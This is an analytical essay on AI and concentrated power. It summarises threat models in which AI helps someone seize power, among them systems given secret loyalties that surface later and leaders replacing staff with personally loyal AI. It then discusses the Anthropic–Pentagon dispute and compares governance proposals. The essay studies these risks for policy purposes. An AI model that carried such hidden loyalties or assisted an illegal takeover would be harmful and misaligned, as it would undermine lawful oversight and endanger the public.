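Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help someone seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that appears only later, perhaps after the army has started using them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might stop it. Their main proposals are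 to train AI to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the strongest systems.

The argument depends on AI reliable enough to replace most of a government's workforce, and there is no known case of such a coup. But it does not require a malicious public, a black ball or even much surveillance. It also gives a stronger reason than Caplan's to fear lock-in, because an AI workforce might never age, tire or change sides.

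MacAskill and Moorhouse include this danger, which they call human takeover, among the problems that AI could bring. They argue that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while courts and legislatures worked at their usual speed. That would be much like keeping today's rate of progress but having everyone awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. The Red Queen race between the state and society, which Acemoglu and Robinson think keeps people free, would be hard to sustain at that pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to the best AI open to many parties.

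### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the United States has already raised the question of who should decide how a powerful state uses AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security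 risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both sides can appeal to the danger of concentrated power. An elected government has good reason to object if a private company decides what its armed forces may do, just as Britain's health service might have objected when Apple and Google blocked its app update. On the other side, many legal limits on surveillance date from a time when no agency could read everything it collected, so surveillance that is lawful today may intrude much more than legislators expected.

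A company's refusal is weak protection because a rival can take the contract. A law against particular uses of AI would bind every supplier, as well as future governments unless they repealed it, and voters would have some say in it.

### Whom the proposals restrict

Politicians and companies have proposed several ways to limit advanced AI, which differ in who decides and whose freedom they reduce.

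| Proposal | Who decides | Whom it restricts | What it means for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The US Congress and a new department | Developers | No access to the most advanced systems |
| "Manchester Compact" | Governments that agree to it | Mainly developers, if governments turn it into rules | Probably little direct effect |
| Capability limits agreed between companies | The companies | Developers that take part | A wait for stronger models |
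| Open models | Each developer and user | Nobody | Private use, but more exposure to other people's misuse |

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems that show certain warning traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, people could lose tools they use now.

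A national ban also has the weakest-link problem, since developers abroad could continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore proposes a worldwide system for monitoring computing power, which governments could use to halt dangerous development. It rates the risk of a permanent bad regime as medium under its own plan, the same as under today's light regulation, and as high if the United States races alone to build dominant AI. These ratings are judgements, but even supporters of a halt see considerable danger in the monitoring system it needs.

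The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a looser arrangement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries could keep their own laws, so the compact would be closer to polycentric governance than to a world authority. How much it restrains anyone will depend on its text, which governments have not yet agreed.

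OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The plan would also let a few companies decide how much AI ability everyone else may have, unless governments or independent bodies could enforce and revise the limits.

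None of these three proposals depends on watching the public. The rules that already apply to ordinary users come mostly from the companies. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks to users of all ages (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), and that it would be able to end conversations with users who keep fixating on violence. Such rules may well be sensible, but users who object can do little except switch to another service.

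This is a large part of the case for open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that publishing weights lets more people decide how AI behaves and lets outside researchers study it. When a person runs a model at home, there is also no company reading the conversation. Kapoor and colleagues think critics should measure *marginal risk*, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and books.

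By that standard, the laboratory trial gives little reason to have kept the models of mid-2025 closed, at least on the basis of what they offered novices. The case for open release is much harder to make for a model that can break into a hardened network for $168. One compromise would be to let defenders use such a model for a year before anyone publishes a comparable one. Software companies could fix many of the flaws in their products in that time. A year would help much less against a model that helped people make new pathogens, because defences against disease take much longer to build.
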